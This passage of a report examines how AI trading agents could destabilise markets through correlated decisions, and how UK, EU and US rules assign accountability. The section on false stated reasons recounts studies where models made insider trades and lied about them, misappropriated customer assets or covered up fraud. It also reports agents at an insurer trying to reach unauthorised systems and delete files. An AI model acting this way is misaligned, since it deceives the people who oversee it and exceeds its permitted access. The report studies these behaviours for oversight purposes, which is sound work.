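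Opacity can even make the system slightly more stable. If other traders know a fund's trading rule, they can sell just before the fund does and buy back from it at a lower price, which makes the price fall further. This is harder to do to an agent whose next trade is hard to predict.

### Where the accounts disagree

The main accounts all describe uniformity as dangerous, but they differ on what is wrong with the models. Hall worries that a small change in a neural network's inputs can produce a large mistake. Danielsson and Uthemann treat AI mainly as a rational agent that maximises whatever its owner asks it to. In their account of a run, the agents may be right to sell, because the last bank to sell faces bankruptcy.

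An explanation would help much more if a shared model has misread the accounts than if each agent is selling because it correctly expects the others to sell. In the first case, finding the error gives everyone a reason to stop selling. In the second, even a perfect explanation would only confirm that running is sensible, so the authorities would need to change the incentives, for instance by lending to banks quickly enough that running is no longer worthwhile. Danielsson combines the two concerns by arguing that models have the least information about the rare events in which their decisions matter most.

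Cecchetti and colleagues rank eleven existing features of AI by how many of five sources of systemic risk, such as common exposures and borrowing, each one affects. Difficulty in monitoring AI affects all five, while concentration among providers and uniformity of models affect four each. Inscrutability affects only one, the risk of runs. The table may understate how much explanations should matter to supervisors, because it lists "monitoring challenges" and "opacity and concealment" separately from inscrutability, though the report attributes both partly to the complexity of AI systems. The ranking also reflects the researchers' own judgement. It counts links without measuring their strength, and they warn that a feature with two links could be more dangerous than one with four.

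The Bank of England's April 2025 report is more tentative than any of these and treats nearly every effect as uncertain. That October, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 sounds more concerned. It says recent incidents show how hard it is to control individual agents and their interactions, although it connects these incidents mainly to cyber and operational risks, not to trading.

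### Why AI might steady markets instead

AI may raise r less than these accounts suggest, because people's decisions are already correlated. Cecchetti and colleagues note that risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and that four companies supply more than half of the market for financial risk management systems. Danielsson believes that people are still more varied than AI, and therefore more stabilising. That is plausible, but to compare them we need a value of r for human managers as well as for agents. If r is 0.3 for both, replacing people with agents changes only how fast decisions are made.

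Better use of information could also prevent some crises. The Bank of England's report suggests that AI could help firms manage their risks, so that fewer of them have borrowed too much when prices fall. The hedge fund in the example above would not have had to sell anything if it had started with £50 million of its own money. The report also says that fund managers may use AI to offer clients more customised investments, which would tend to make their holdings less alike. Hall accepts that new models may increase diversity at first, since firms can train them on different data and for different time horizons, but expects the models to converge later.

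Firms' instructions may matter as much as their choice of model. Suppose all 100 funds use the same model, which interprets all news in the same way. Half tell their agents to sell when credit quality worsens. The other half, long-term investors such as insurers, tell theirs to buy when other investors are selling. If the correlation is 0.3 within each half and −0.3 between the halves, the funds' total has a standard deviation of £84 million, compared with £100 million for funds that decide independently. It is lower because the shared model leads one half to buy when the other half sells.

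This works only while the second half keeps buying. If the price falls far enough, those funds may reach their own loss limits and start selling too. The correlation between the halves then changes from −0.3 to 0.3, and the standard deviation rises from £84 million to £554 million. A supervisor could find the loss limits in the funds' documents, but not the price at which the agents would start selling because of the fall itself.

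## What have experiments with generative models in simulated markets found?

To learn when a fund's agent would start selling, a supervisor can put the same model in a simulated market and let the price fall. Researchers have run experiments like this since 2024, several of them based on laboratory studies of people. The models mostly copied other traders less than people do, and often kept prices closer to an asset's value. But their decisions also varied less than people's, and one study found that more capable models trade more alike. These findings are compatible because traders can make the same decision without copying each other.

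### Do language models follow the crowd?

In 2009 the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested 32 financial professionals for herding. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) replaced the professionals with four language models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

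The traders play in groups of eight. They can buy or sell an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader privately sees a signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. Everyone also sees the earlier trades. After each trade, a computer resets the price to the asset's expected value based only on the trades so far.

The price starts at 50. A trader with a white signal expects a value of 0.7 × 100 = 70 and buys, so the price rises to 70. If the next trader has a blue signal, the two signals cancel out, the asset is worth 50 on average, and the trader should sell at 70. If the next trader also has a white signal, the asset is worth about 84 on average, and the trader should buy. Traders never gain by copying others in this version, because the price already reflects all the information from earlier trades.

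In a second version, traders can profit by copying others. There is only a 15% chance that any news has arrived, and without news the asset is worth 50 and all trades are random. Traders who receive a signal know that there is news, but the computer that sets the price lacks this information, so it raises the price slowly. After four purchases, one sale and one round without a trade, the price is only about 62. A trader with a blue signal who takes those trades into account should still value the asset at about 83, so they should ignore the signal and buy, which economists call optimal herding.

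The table gives the main results from Hansen and Lee (2026), the later version of the study. Most of the remaining human decisions were not to trade.

| Decision | People, news certain | Models, news certain | People, news uncertain | Models, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal, whichever it was | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Followed one signal, did not trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
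| Herded | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Traded against the majority, whatever the signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

The models never herded, while the professionals herded in only about one decision in twenty. Never herding was partly a mistake, because when news was uncertain, herding was the profitable choice in about 37% of the models' decisions. In the example above, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that a blue signal meant an expected value of 30, so it would sell at 62. An expected value of 30 is right for a trader who has seen no trades.

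The averages combine models that behaved very differently. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 37% and Nova Pro in 38%, both less often than the professionals. The main results come from only four sessions of eight rounds for each version.

Hansen and Lee then added guidance on how to make the most profitable decision, much as a firm might when it adapts a model for trading. When news was uncertain, the models herded in 47% of decisions and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 units to about 15, though they took only a little over half of their opportunities to herd profitably. Promising more money without the guidance had almost no effect. The models herded in 0.4% of decisions when the instructions valued each unit of profit at £1 million. So models may lose their independence at firms that tune them for profit.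 This kind of herding makes sense for each trader, but it can push the price too far if the first few trades were wrong.

Another variation changed only the colours. The models followed their signals in 98.5% of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad news, but in only 51% when the colours were swapped. In a quarter of decisions with the swapped colours, they did the opposite, buying on bad news and selling on good. The instructions explained the colours both times, so the models' training seems to have partly overridden the instructions. A firm could run into this by accident, since share-price screens in mainland China show rises in red.

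### Do markets of models produce bubbles?

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, tested models in a kind of market that has produced bubbles in experiments on people since the 1980s. Twenty copies of one model each started with 4 shares and 100 units of cash, and traded for 30 periods. Each period, a share paid an average dividend of 0.7 and cash earned 5% interest. The experimenters redeemed every share for 14 at the end. Since 0.7 / 0.05 = 14, a share was worth 14 throughout.

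The typical gap between price and the share's value of 14 (the square root of the mean squared difference) was about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o. It was 4.2 for Grok-2, where the price rose and then crashed, as prices often do in human markets, and 5.1 for GPT-3.5, where the price kept rising. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced the opposite of a bubble, with prices that were well below 14 and later recovered. Even with the worst model, prices stayed far closer to value than they did with people. In 19 human markets, the average price was typically about 21 away from value, which is more than the share was worth.

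The researchers also ran three markets with 24 agents, four from each of the six models. The price stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third formed a bubble with a lower peak than in the human markets. Mixing models did not guarantee a stable price, though three runs are too few to estimate how often mixed markets form bubbles.

The asset was easy to value, with at most one division, because the instructions gave the dividends, the interest rate and the final payment of 14. The models' training data probably also included descriptions of this type of experiment, since economists have been writing about it for decades. A water company's bonds, by contrast, come with no guarantee of redemption at a known price whatever happens to the company.

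Henning and colleagues inferred that the models' strategies varied less than people's because the agents finished with more similar amounts of wealth. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because opposite strategies can produce similar wealth. At a price of 14, a share's average dividend is 5%, the same as the interest on cash, so an agent that held only shares would finish with about the same wealth on average as one that held only cash.

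There is more direct evidence in del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, which repeated an experiment on forecasting. Six agents, all running GPT-3.5 or all running GPT-4, predicted the next price of a good for 50 periods, and their average forecast helped to determine that price. In a version that resembles a stock market, the rule was

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + a small random amount

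If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60, apart from the random amount. If they all forecast 70, it is about 69.5, so their mistake nearly comes true. In a second version, which resembles a market for crops, farmers who expect a high price grow more and so bring the price down:

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + a small random amount

Here a forecast of 70 leads to a price of about 50.5, and the agents find out at once that they were wrong.

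With the models, prices settled quickly in the crop market and slowly in the stock market, as they do with people. This happened only when the models were set to allow plenty of random variation and each agent could see its own reasoning from at least the previous three periods. The researchers estimated how much each agent's forecasts depended on the last price, the recent trend, the agent's own last forecast and the true value of 60. The models' forecasting methods varied less than people's did.

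That lack of variety matters more in the stock market. Suppose each of six forecasters is typically wrong by 6. If their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts is typically wrong by about 2.4. If they all make the same error, the average is typically wrong by 6, and about 95% of that error passes into the price.

Lopez-Lira found that a market failed to correct an overpriced share even with GPT-4o, the model that had kept prices close to 14. Eight agents traded a share worth $28. The price rose towards $28 when it started at $14, but when it started at $56 it was still far too high after 15 rounds, and many of the agents still overvalued the share.

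The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Henning and colleagues told every agent to maximise its earnings. Lopez-Lira gave the agents roles, and two of the eight were optimists that treated prices as too low, with no pessimists to balance them. The agents kept to their roles even when they lost money, so losses did not make the optimists less optimistic. It would therefore be a mistake to certify GPT-4o as stabilising or destabilising without knowing what firms will tell it to do. Hansen and Lee (2026) also cite an experiment by Muntoni in which AI agents produced calmer prices than people, but only with some prompts and settings.

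The choice of model can matter more in other markets. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents running Claude models swapped books on behalf of the company's employees, and the researchers re-ran each market dozens of times. The model affected an agent's negotiating results more than its instructions did. Which matters more probably depends on how much the instructions differ, and those for an optimist and a neutral investor differ a great deal.

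### Do more capable models trade more alike?

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly different models trade. Any competent trader should buy a share that is worth $120 and costs $100, and agreement on this helps to correct the price. The researchers therefore removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between value and price explained. They compared the rest, which was the models' response to things like recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions.

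Seven models traded in the same 64 invented situations, giving 21 pairs to compare. Trades were more closely correlated between more capable models, as measured by two general tests unrelated to finance. Capability and whether two models came from the same company together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on the test. Coming from the same company had no significant effect by itself. If this holds for models in use, requiring funds to buy from different vendors would do little to diversify their trades.

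The overall correlation was also high. About half of the remaining variance was shared, which means a correlation of nearly 0.5. If the 100 funds in the earlier example had that correlation, the standard deviation of their total daily purchases would be almost £700 million, compared with £100 million if they were independent.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a separate study of a prediction market, where ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. By the usual formula for effective sample size, this would mean a correlation of nearly 0.7 between forecasters.

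The link with capability is tentative. Each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could produce much of the trend, and the standard significance tests overstate the result's certainty.

The second reason is that weaker models may just give more erratic answers. Suppose a weak model's trades have a shared part with a variance of 1 and a random part with a variance of 3. The correlation between two of these models is 1/4. If a better model has the same shared part but a random part with a variance of only 1, the correlation rises to 1/2. With thousands of agents, the random parts cancel out, so the market swings just as much with either model. Ross and colleagues recognise that risk rises only if the shared part grows. Their estimate of the shared part covers all the models together, so it does not show whether better models have a larger one.

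They also ran a market with a single asset, whose value started at 100, jumped to 120 and then dropped to 90. Each run combined traders who bought and sold at random with copies of one model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. As the models' share of the market grew, the price stayed closer to the true value. With no random traders left, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini, 1.69 for Haiku and 2.10 for Sonnet. Sonnet was the most capable of the three, but it placed smaller orders when the price was wrong and so corrected it more slowly.

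In the last experiment, every agent read eight comments in each round, all of which falsely claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. For example, if the true value was 120 and the price was 105, an agent that believed the comments would value the asset below 100 and sell when it should have bought. In markets made up entirely of models, the average error was five to seven times as large as among random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. When the comments were ordinary and mixed, the figure was 100% for all three.

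So similar behaviour helped the market when the agents' information was good and harmed it when the information was bad. But real commentators rarely all agree, and few tell investors exactly which estimate to use. The experiment had no human traders, so it cannot show that people would have resisted the false comments better. It also does not show that more capable models do more damage, because each run used copies of one model, and copies of a weak model also have a lot in common.

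### How can models herd less and still act alike?

Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own signal as a colour, which left almost nothing to interpret. Agents at real funds have to work out their signals by reading the water company's accounts. If they all run the same model, they may draw similar conclusions, so their signals may not be very independent.

Suppose that 100 agents each judge correctly 70% of the time whether to sell the water bonds, and that none looks at what the others do. If their errors are independent, about 30 will be wrong on a typical day, and the majority will almost never be wrong. If they all read the accounts in the same way, they will all be right on 70% of days and all wrong on the other 30%. A test for herding would give a score of zero in both cases, but the method that Ross and colleagues used would show a high correlation in the second.

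Reports about central banks' work on AI often use "herding" for both copying others and reacting in unison. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) says that the Bank's tests will focus on herding. But in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, Constantin (2026) reports that Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, warned about agents that react in unison, which they could do without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee therefore don't test that warning, and they explicitly leave the effects of shared models to other research.

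Less herding would still be useful. If thirty funds misread the accounts and sell, a fund whose agent relies on its own, different reading may buy the bonds, which limits how far the error spreads. But this only works while some funds use models that read the accounts differently, and there will be fewer such funds if better models do reach similar conclusions whichever company makes them.

A fund can test which kind of behaviour led to a sale by running its agent again on the same documents, with the day's prices and trades removed. If the agent still sells, it would have sold without seeing the others sell, and if not, it was responding to the market. The authorities would want to know this before pausing trading. A pause may calm herd selling by interrupting the trades that others would copy, but agents that have all misread the accounts would probably keep selling when the market reopened.

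### Traders that learn to collude

The simulation by Dou, Goldstein and Ji that Hall cited used reinforcement learning rather than generative models. Its trading programs tried many trades and repeated the profitable ones, without reading news or generating text. Lopez-Lira describes two ways in which these programs came to earn more than competition would allow.

One was a price trigger, similar to the one in the earlier example of two market-makers. Each program traded gently as long as the price stayed within a normal range. When the price moved outside that range, the programs traded aggressively for a while, which made it unprofitable for any of them to take more than its share.

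The programs could also come to trade gently without any threat. A program might try aggressive trading a few times, lose money by bad luck and stop. Because it rarely tried again, it never learned that aggressive trading was profitable on average. If all the programs made this mistake, they would trade gently and earn more. Investigators would find it hard to call this a conspiracy, since no program was responding to what another had done.

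Neither result applies directly to a language model with fixed parameters, but both would apply more closely if a firm used reinforcement learning to train a language model on its trading profits. Hansen and Lee treat collusion as separate from herding because collusion involves coordination, whereas a trader can follow a herd without anyone's cooperation.

### From simulated markets to real ones

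The market experiments by Henning and colleagues, Lopez-Lira, and Ross and colleagues each had only one asset. In the first two, agents could not borrow money or sell shares they did not own. The ban on borrowing rules out fire sales by indebted funds, which can spread a fall in one bond to others unrelated to the original problem. An agent that behaves sensibly when trading a single stock with its own money may be part of a much less stable system when its fund has borrowed four-fifths of what it invests.

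Most of the models are also old. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran theirs in March and April 2024, and several of the models Henning and colleagues tested are from the same year. Newer models would probably value a simple asset more accurately, since GPT-4o already did much better than GPT-3.5. They might also use the information in other traders' decisions, and so herd when herding is profitable. If Ross and colleagues are right, newer models would also resemble each other more. The old results may therefore understate how accurate prices would be in normal conditions and overstate how varied the agents would be.

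Wang and Saxena used more recent models: gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash. They recorded how the models traded a single position and then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made decisions in the same way. In a crash about as large as the one in May 2010, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%, though no one had fed them false information. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the model removed the effect.

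These agents were reacting to past prices. Hansen and Lee distinguish this from herding, in which a trader ignores private information. An agent could therefore show no herding in a test and still make a crash worse. The number 400 does not establish a threshold for real markets, where the effect would depend on how much of the trading the agents did and how many other investors were willing to buy.

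Larger simulations can look quite realistic. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, reports that the TwinMarket simulation ran up to 1,000 agents and reproduced two well-known features of real markets. Extreme days were more common than a bell curve would predict, and volatile days tended to cluster. But simulations with simple rule-based traders can produce the same features, so the resemblance does not show that the agents behave like real investors. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, recommends treating such simulations as a source of hypotheses.

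To test those hypotheses, researchers would need records of real trades by AI agents. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied standard measures of herding to live trading by agents, and none that recorded coordination between agents at different firms in a live market.

One of those measures, named after Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, compares the funds' trades in one security with their trades in general. Suppose half of all trades by funds in a quarter are sales, but 65 of the 100 funds that traded the water bonds sold them. The excess is 15 percentage points, or about 11 after subtracting the average difference expected by chance. Economists call this a measure of herding, but the result would be the same whether the funds had copied each other or had all interpreted the accounts the same way.

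The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market, described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). BIS announced the project on 4 June 2026. Language models will act as portfolio managers, alongside managers that follow written rules. The researchers want to see how the models interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to limits over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. According to a BIS project poster, they will also look for amplification under stress and test ways to change the agents' behaviour.

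The same three institutions are also studying safeguards, including market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches in case faulty AI models cause a crash, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, a Hong Kong news report from June.

BIS lists Project Logos as ongoing and had posted no results by the end of August 2026. The comparison with rule-based managers should show whether language models add a new source of correlation to firms that already use algorithms. It will not show what happens when a model replaces a human portfolio manager. Testing that would require people to manage the same portfolios with the same information, as professionals did in Cipriani and Guarino's much simpler market.

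## Who answers for a decision that no manager can explain?

A firm is responsible for what its AI agents do, and in the UK named managers can be too. The usual test is whether those managers took reasonable care, which a regulator can judge without knowing why the agent acted. This test works fairly well for ordinary failures but badly for offences that depend on what somebody knew or intended, and for harm that many careful firms cause together.

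### When the stated reason is false

A 2023 simulation shows why a firm may not solve the problem by making each agent write down its reasons. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, a simulated job as a stock trader. Emails told the model that the company was doing badly and needed better results, and it searched for promising trades but found none. Then a trader sent it a tip about an unannounced merger. The model's manager had already made clear that the company did not accept trading on inside information.

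GPT-4 bought the shares anyway in about three-quarters of the runs. In roughly nine out of ten of those, its report to the manager gave another reason, such as market trends, and left out the tip. So about two-thirds of all runs ended with an illegal trade and a false account of it. When the manager asked directly whether the model had known about the merger, GPT-4 usually answered no.

In written reasoning that the manager supposedly could not see, the model often mentioned both the tip and the need to hide it. A compliance officer would have caught many of these trades by reading that reasoning, but few by reading only the reports. But tests of faithfulness suggest that models sometimes leave the real cause of a decision out of their written reasoning too.

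Removing the pressure to perform made the illegal trade much rarer. Forbidding it in the instructions also helped but did not always work. These results come from one invented scenario and a model that is long out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the whole test on the models that firms buy now.

Staff at the Bank of Italy at first failed to reproduce even the insider trading. They then built a related test, named after the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) had various models play the chief executive of a financial firm and checked whether they would take customers' assets to repay the firm's debts. The models differed greatly in how readily they did so. They responded as economic theory predicts to changes in their risk tolerance, the profit they could expect and the regulation they faced, but not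 to changes in corporate governance. This is a problem for boards, because governance is the factor they control most directly. The study did not test whether the models would lie about what they had done.

Newer models have not all improved. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits and then gave them criminal instructions. Twelve models followed the instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven did so systematically. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted, as did OpenAI's o3 and GPT 5.2. Sonnet 3.5 dates from 2024, so age does not explain the difference. The researchers developed the scenario on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and had their "a-ha" moment when it first stated that it was covering up fraud. A scenario found this way shows that the failure is possible but does not measure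 how often it would happen in an ordinary office.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, described a case at a large life insurer in its final report in October, according to DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026). The insurer's testers could manipulate AI agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A manager who had read only the agents' instructions would have had no reason to expect this.

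### Named managers and whole boards

In the UK, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime lets regulators hold individuals responsible. It began with banks in 2016, after a financial crisis for which few senior bankers faced a penalty. Each senior manager has a written statement of the parts of the business they run. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in one of those parts, the regulator can penalise the manager, but it must show that they did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach.

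The FCA applies the law to AI, even though it was not written for AI. According to DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update*, AI in larger firms falls under both the head of operations and the head of risk, and a manager responsible for a business area is also responsible for the AI used there. So if the pension fund's agent broke a rule when it sold the water bonds, three managers might have to answer for it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks none of them could escape responsibility just by blaming colleagues in IT or risk.

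When three people share responsibility, each may assume another is watching the agent. One solution would be to make a single manager responsible for AI. According to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, the FCA has consulted on that idea and on the alternative of giving all senior managers guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. A single AI manager would be easy to identify after a failure, but might know little about bonds, and the head of bonds might pay less attention to the agent.

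Managers have been asking for clearer guidance for some time. In January 2026, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported that legal experts wanted the FCA to fill gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings. Addleshaw Goddard notes that UK regulators do not plan new rules specific to AI. The FCA instead promised examples of good and poor practice, which it published in October in *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026). A month later, the lawyer Rundle (2026) complained in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* that the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

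Australia has a regime for individuals that resembles the British one, but elsewhere the duty more often falls on the board as a whole. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes a financial firm's management body ultimately responsible for its technology risks. In the US, shareholders who sue the directors of a Delaware company for poor oversight usually have to show bad faith, for example that the directors never tried to set up a system for reporting problems or ignored clear warnings. Shareholders would therefore struggle to win a case against a board that read a monthly report on its AI agents, even if no director understood the models.

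The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), voluntary guidance published for consultation in June, suggests that boards decide which uses of AI to prohibit, such as fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. It also suggests that boards receive enough information to check whether earlier decisions about AI still make sense, including decisions not to use it.

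### What is a reasonable step?

A case about ordinary software is the best guide to how a regulator might treat an AI failure. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It faulted him for not making sure that the bank got enough assurance from its main supplier that the supplier was ready. It did not expect him to have found the faults in the software himself.

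A manager could fail in the same way over an AI agent. Most UK firms rely mainly on vendors' assurances about the safety of the AI systems they buy, but the TSB case suggests that this practice is not necessarily reasonable just because it is common. Researchers have also shown in experiments that a model can give a false reason for a trade, so a manager can hardly claim that asking the agent why it traded and filing the answer is a reasonable step.

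Without knowing why an agent made a particular decision, a manager can still find out much of what they need to know, including what the agent has permission to do, how often it made serious mistakes in testing, and who will notice if it starts behaving differently. They can also require the vendor to announce changes to the model. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) predicts that enforcement will come mainly from failures to meet existing duties like these, including poor governance and oversight.

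The June version of the FSB's guidance describes a different insurer that used a language model to help staff process claims. The vendor admitted it did not fully understand how the model produced its outputs. The insurer had the model draw on the company's own insurance documents and show its reasoning, but knew that such reasoning can be inaccurate. It therefore gave the system to only some of its claims staff, required a qualified person to check every output, and sent nothing from the model directly to customers. It planned more tests before going further.

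If one of those customers later suffered a loss, the manager in charge could describe each of these steps to a regulator. The steps would show that the manager knew the model's decisions could not be explained and limited the damage it could do, though they would not explain the decision on that customer's claim. That is probably the most that "reasonable" can mean for a system like this. Where the possible damage is too large to limit, the reasonable step is not to use the model.

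### Offences that depend on what someone knew

Reasonable care does not settle every case, because some offences depend on a person's state of mind. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can trade against them. The orders make demand or supply look greater than it is. In 2015 a US jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing with a rule-based program. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for large orders to act as a decoy, so the program's specification was evidence of his intent.

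Suppose a firm tells an AI agent only to maximise profit, and the agent starts placing and cancelling large orders in the same pattern as Coscia. Other traders lose as much money as his victims did, but nobody at the firm asked for decoy orders. Even if the agent's written reasoning included "place a decoy order", that would not show what any person at the firm intended. Prosecutors can't charge the model instead, because it is not a legal person.

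The gap is narrower than this example suggests, because many rules do not require intent.

| Rule | What the authority has to show | If an agent acted without anyone's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing | Intent to cancel the orders before anyone traded | Someone at the firm must have had the intent |
| UK and EU civil rules on manipulation | Orders gave, or were likely to give, a false or misleading signal | The firm can be liable |
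| UK criminal offence of insider dealing | An individual knew that they had inside information | There may be nobody to convict |
| UK and EU civil rules on insider dealing | Someone had inside information and used it; courts normally presume the use | The firm may be liable, but could dispute that it "had" a tip that only the agent received |

An agent makes the investigator's job easier in some ways. It is difficult to prove that a tip caused a human trader's purchase, because nobody can find out what the trader would have done without it. If the trader is an agent, the investigator can rerun the case many times with and without the tip, though these tests can't show whether any manager knew.

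If an offence requires knowledge, a firm has an incentive to stay ignorant. A bank that never reads its agents' written reasoning can truthfully say it did not know about a crime, but if it reads the reasoning and discovers one, it has to act. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it. This approach works better against a manager who switched off monitoring after a worrying message than against one who never paid for monitoring.

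Before language models were common, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argued in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021) that rules based on intent fit badly with trading systems that learn their own strategies. The simplest remedy would be to drop intent and judge orders by their effects, as the European civil rules on manipulation largely do. But honest traders also cancel most of their orders, because prices move. Without an intent requirement, it is hard to write a criminal rule that would convict Coscia but not honest traders.

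A bill that the US senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced in December 2023 would have made anyone who deployed an AI model liable for the model's conduct as if it were their own, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Firms would not have benefited from failing to monitor their models, since a firm that did no monitoring could not have used this defence. The bill did not pass, but it shows how the law might avoid the question of what a model "intends". This approach would also bring the law on market abuse closer to the Senior Managers regime, with the same uncertainty about what steps are enough.

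The UK has one criminal offence that applies directly to financial stability. A senior banker whose decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years if the banker knew of the risk and their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. An agent's decision to buy £10 billion of long-dated bonds would not count as the banker's decision. The banker might still be convicted for letting the agent buy bonds without a limit, but only if prosecutors could prove that the banker knew this might cause the bank to fail. Prosecutors would find this harder to prove the less the banker understood about the model.

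### Can a person approve every action?

All these difficulties would shrink if a person had to approve each action before it took effect, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. Someone would always know about the trade, and a conscientious approver could also supply the missing reason for it. If the fund manager reads the water company's accounts and approves the sale because refinancing costs are too high, the firm has a true reason for selling, whatever led the agent to propose it.

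Human approval takes time, and agents leave little time for it. The FSB points out that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. If an agent takes 300 steps and a person spends one minute on each, approval adds five hours to the job. It also defeats the purpose of an agent designed to run unsupervised. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer has spoken of plans for agents that can run by themselves for hours, although security concerns meant that the longer-running ones were not yet ready for corporate use.

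Approving only the final action saves time, but it leaves the approver dependent on the material the agent has gathered. People also tend to accept what a machine suggests, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured this bias by asking 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

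When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time, and the accuracy of the very experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 trades, 30 of them bad, and the people who approve them are as easily misled as these radiologists. The most experienced approvers would stop about 14 of the bad trades and the least experienced about 6. Their approval would be a useful filter, but a poor basis for saying that a human made the decision. Approvers in finance could do better or worse than this. A trader has more chance than a radiologist to look for other evidence, but the radiologists saw the whole image, while an approver may see only a summary that the agent wrote.

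Experience helps, but relying on AI may erode it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. A few months after they began using AI for some patients, the rate in colonoscopies without AI was 22.4%. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. The FSB's final report also lists loss of skill among the risks of AI, as DIGIT notes. A credit analyst who has spent three years approving a model's memos without writing one may no longer notice what a bad memo has left out.

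Human approval can even make accountability worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. If a junior trader approves 400 orders a day and one leads to a loss, the bank could blame the trader when the regulator asks who was responsible. The executives who decided that one person could check that many orders might escape scrutiny.

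The FSB therefore asks for oversight by people with the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests that firms investigate staff who approve everything, which may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But a high approval rate could also mean that the agent's proposals are good. A bank could tell the difference by slipping 20 bad proposals into a month's work and counting how many the approver stops, with a safeguard to block any that the approver misses.

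During 2026, officials became openly sceptical about relying on human approval. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB considered retaining overall accountability more important. In its June consultation, the FSB called real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical as the use of agents grows, and accepted that machines may have to do most of the active monitoring. Later that month Breeden, who doubted that people could realistically approve every agent action, said that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents and that the authorities might need better frameworks for accountability.

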